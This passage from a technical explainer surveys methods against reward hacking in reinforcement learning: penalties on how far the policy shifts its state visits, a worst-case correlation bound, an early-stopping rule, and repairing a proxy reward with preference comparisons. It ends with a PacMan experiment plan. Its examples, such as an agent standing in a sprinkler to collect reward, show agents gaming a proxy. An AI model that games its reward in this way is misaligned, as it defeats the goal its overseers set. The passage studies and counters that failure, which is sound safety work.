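$$\hat V(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where V̂ is the predicted return, averaged per step, and χ² is the measure of changed visits used in their bound on reward hacking. σ is the standard deviation of the predicted reward under the starting policy, and *r* is the correlation between the predicted and true rewards. With a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.44σ, and with 0.5 it is 0.87σ, so a worse proxy calls for a stronger limit. The visit frequencies are usually unknown, so another network has to estimate the difference between the two policies.

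This kind of penalty gave higher true reward than penalising actions in every environment tested. In some of them, it was hard to find an action penalty that both prevented reward hacking and allowed a meaningful improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent for the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. If *x* is the improvement in predicted reward, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations, then

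$$\text{true improvement} \ge r x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}$$

If the predicted and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the predicted reward improves by 1 and χ² is 1, the newer bound guarantees a true improvement of 0.9, compared with 0.63 under the earlier bound. In five environments, agents trained with the newer method did better under the worst-case reward than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

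Both methods need the correlation, which the trainer can only estimate from scored matches. Like the earlier bound, the new one doesn't cover a policy that visits states the starting policy never visits, so it is hard to use when the agent practices in a different setting from its matches. In Pong against a wall, no practice state includes an opponent, so χ² is infinite whatever the agent does.

### Stopping in time

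The rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* stops training once the gain in predicted return is too small for how far the policy had to move to get it:

$$\frac{\hat V(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat V(\pi_i)}{\lVert d_{i+1} - d_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert\hat R\rVert$$

Here *d_i* lists policy *i*'s discounted visits to each state and action, and θ is the largest angle that the trainer thinks could separate the predicted and true rewards. ‖R̂‖ is the size of the part of the predicted reward that a change of policy can affect. With θ = 30°, the trainer stops once the predicted reward gained per unit of movement falls below half the highest possible rate.

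In the paper's small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 tests. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it stopped training so early that it lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the policy can end up as bad as if the trainer had never stopped.

A simpler rule is to stop practising when match results no longer improve. This rule requires no assumption about the angle, but match results are noisy. If an agent wins about half its matches, a block of 100 measures its win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a drop from 55% to 50% could easily be chance. Waiting for more matches makes the decision more reliable but lets the damage continue. The rule also misses harm that matches rarely reveal, such as a bad response to an unusual opponent.

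### Repairing the reward

Limits on the policy work best when the starting policy is already good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider the case where it isn't, and correct the reward instead. They start with a hand-written proxy and add a learned correction *g*:

$$\hat R_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = \hat R(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

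In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect comparisons between its attempts and those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. They then refit the correction to all the comparisons so far by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\text{mean}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda\,\text{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

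*L*_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward, and *g*(τ) is the total correction for an attempt τ. The second term discourages corrections where the proxy ranked the two attempts correctly, and the third applies where it ranked them wrongly. For example, if the proxy gives 10 to an attempt that stands in the sprinkler and 4 to one that waters plants, but the judge prefers the second, the correction could raise the 4 or lower the 10. The third term favours lowering the 10. λ shrinks as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so later comparisons can override this preference for lowering scores.

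The tests used pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and tomato watering, with a program choosing between attempts according to the true reward. In every task except traffic control, the repaired rewards produced significantly better policies over nine seeds than every alternative in at least one round. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and repairing the proxy in other ways, and none significantly outperformed the method in any task after the method received its first comparisons.

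Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them with different seeds. The new policies did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Longer training did no harm in the traffic task and improved the pandemic policy. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, probably because the comparisons used to learn the correction didn't include the behaviour that longer training discovered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

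The method also needs a proxy with some useful information. It didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started from a network with random weights. It can also stop too early. If the new policy beats the reference policy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, the comparisons give no reason for further correction, even if a much better policy exists.

A trainer with match scores could get the comparisons by having both policies play matches and ranking the results. The published experiments don't test this, and it would use up matches in every round.

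### Checking the finished agent

The final evaluation needs new matches that were not used to choose the agent. If the trainer saved 20 versions and kept the one with the best results, some of that version's advantage was probably luck.

McKinney and colleagues' relearning test involves training new agents on the frozen reward to see whether it works without the first agent's training history. The insulin result is a reason to repeat this test with longer training. Each new agent needs about as much practice as the original.

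The trainer should also repeat the whole procedure with several seeds, because one strong agent can be a fluke, as the GuanDan replications showed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the two best and two worst of their nine seeds and averaged the other five. This reduces the influence of extreme runs, but it can hide a method's occasional bad failures, so the worst result is worth reporting too.

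### A test plan for PacMan

In PacMan, the agent practises in a maze without ghosts. To test whether predicted rewards make this practice useful, a trainer can record the practice score the game calculates and hide it from the agent. With a physical robot, a person would have to score a sample of practice episodes. The numbers below are reasonable starting points.

1. Let an untrained agent play 500 matches without practice. Black out the score display, fit five predictors to 400 of the matches and hold out the other 100.
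2. Require the predictors to detect at least 95% of the pellets eaten in the held-out matches, with false rewards on fewer than one step in 1,000. With 300 practice steps after each match, that limit still allows about one false reward every three matches.
3. Erase the ghosts from some images, which shouldn't change the reward for a pellet. Erase the pellet that PacMan is about to eat, which should remove the reward. Then run 50 practice episodes and compare the predictions with the hidden score.
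4. Make five copies of the agent and let each play 1,500 more matches. One doesn't practise. The others practise on the frozen predictors' average, on refreshed predictors with a disagreement penalty, on the true practice score, and on the output of a random network.
5. Refit the refreshed predictors every 100 matches, using all matches so far. Stop an agent's practice if its average score over 200 matches falls more than two standard errors below its best earlier block, and go back to the copy saved then.
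6. Test each final agent in 200 new matches. Freeze the final predictors and train new agents on them, for the usual time and for four times as long.
7. Repeat everything with ten seeds, including fitting the predictors, and compare the agents within each seed.

The trainer should set the thresholds and choose the main comparison before starting. Suppose practice on the refreshed predictors raises the match score by an average of 12 points across the ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval is then 12 ± 14, which includes zero, so practice may not help. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be 12 ± 7.

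The other copies help to explain a disappointing result:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Even the true practice score doesn't help | Practice without ghosts doesn't teach what matches require | Change the practice environment |
| The true practice score helps, but the predictors don't | The predictions are wrong in practice | Inspect the episodes where they differ most from the hidden score |
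| The random network helps as much as the predictors | The benefit comes from extra activity, not from the reward | Don't credit the predictors |
| Practice helps at first, then match scores fall, even with the true practice score | The agent is learning routes that are dangerous when there are ghosts | Practise less, or try a meta-gradient reward |
| The first agent does well, but new agents trained on the frozen predictors do badly | The predictors give beginners poor guidance | Add more matches by beginners to the data |
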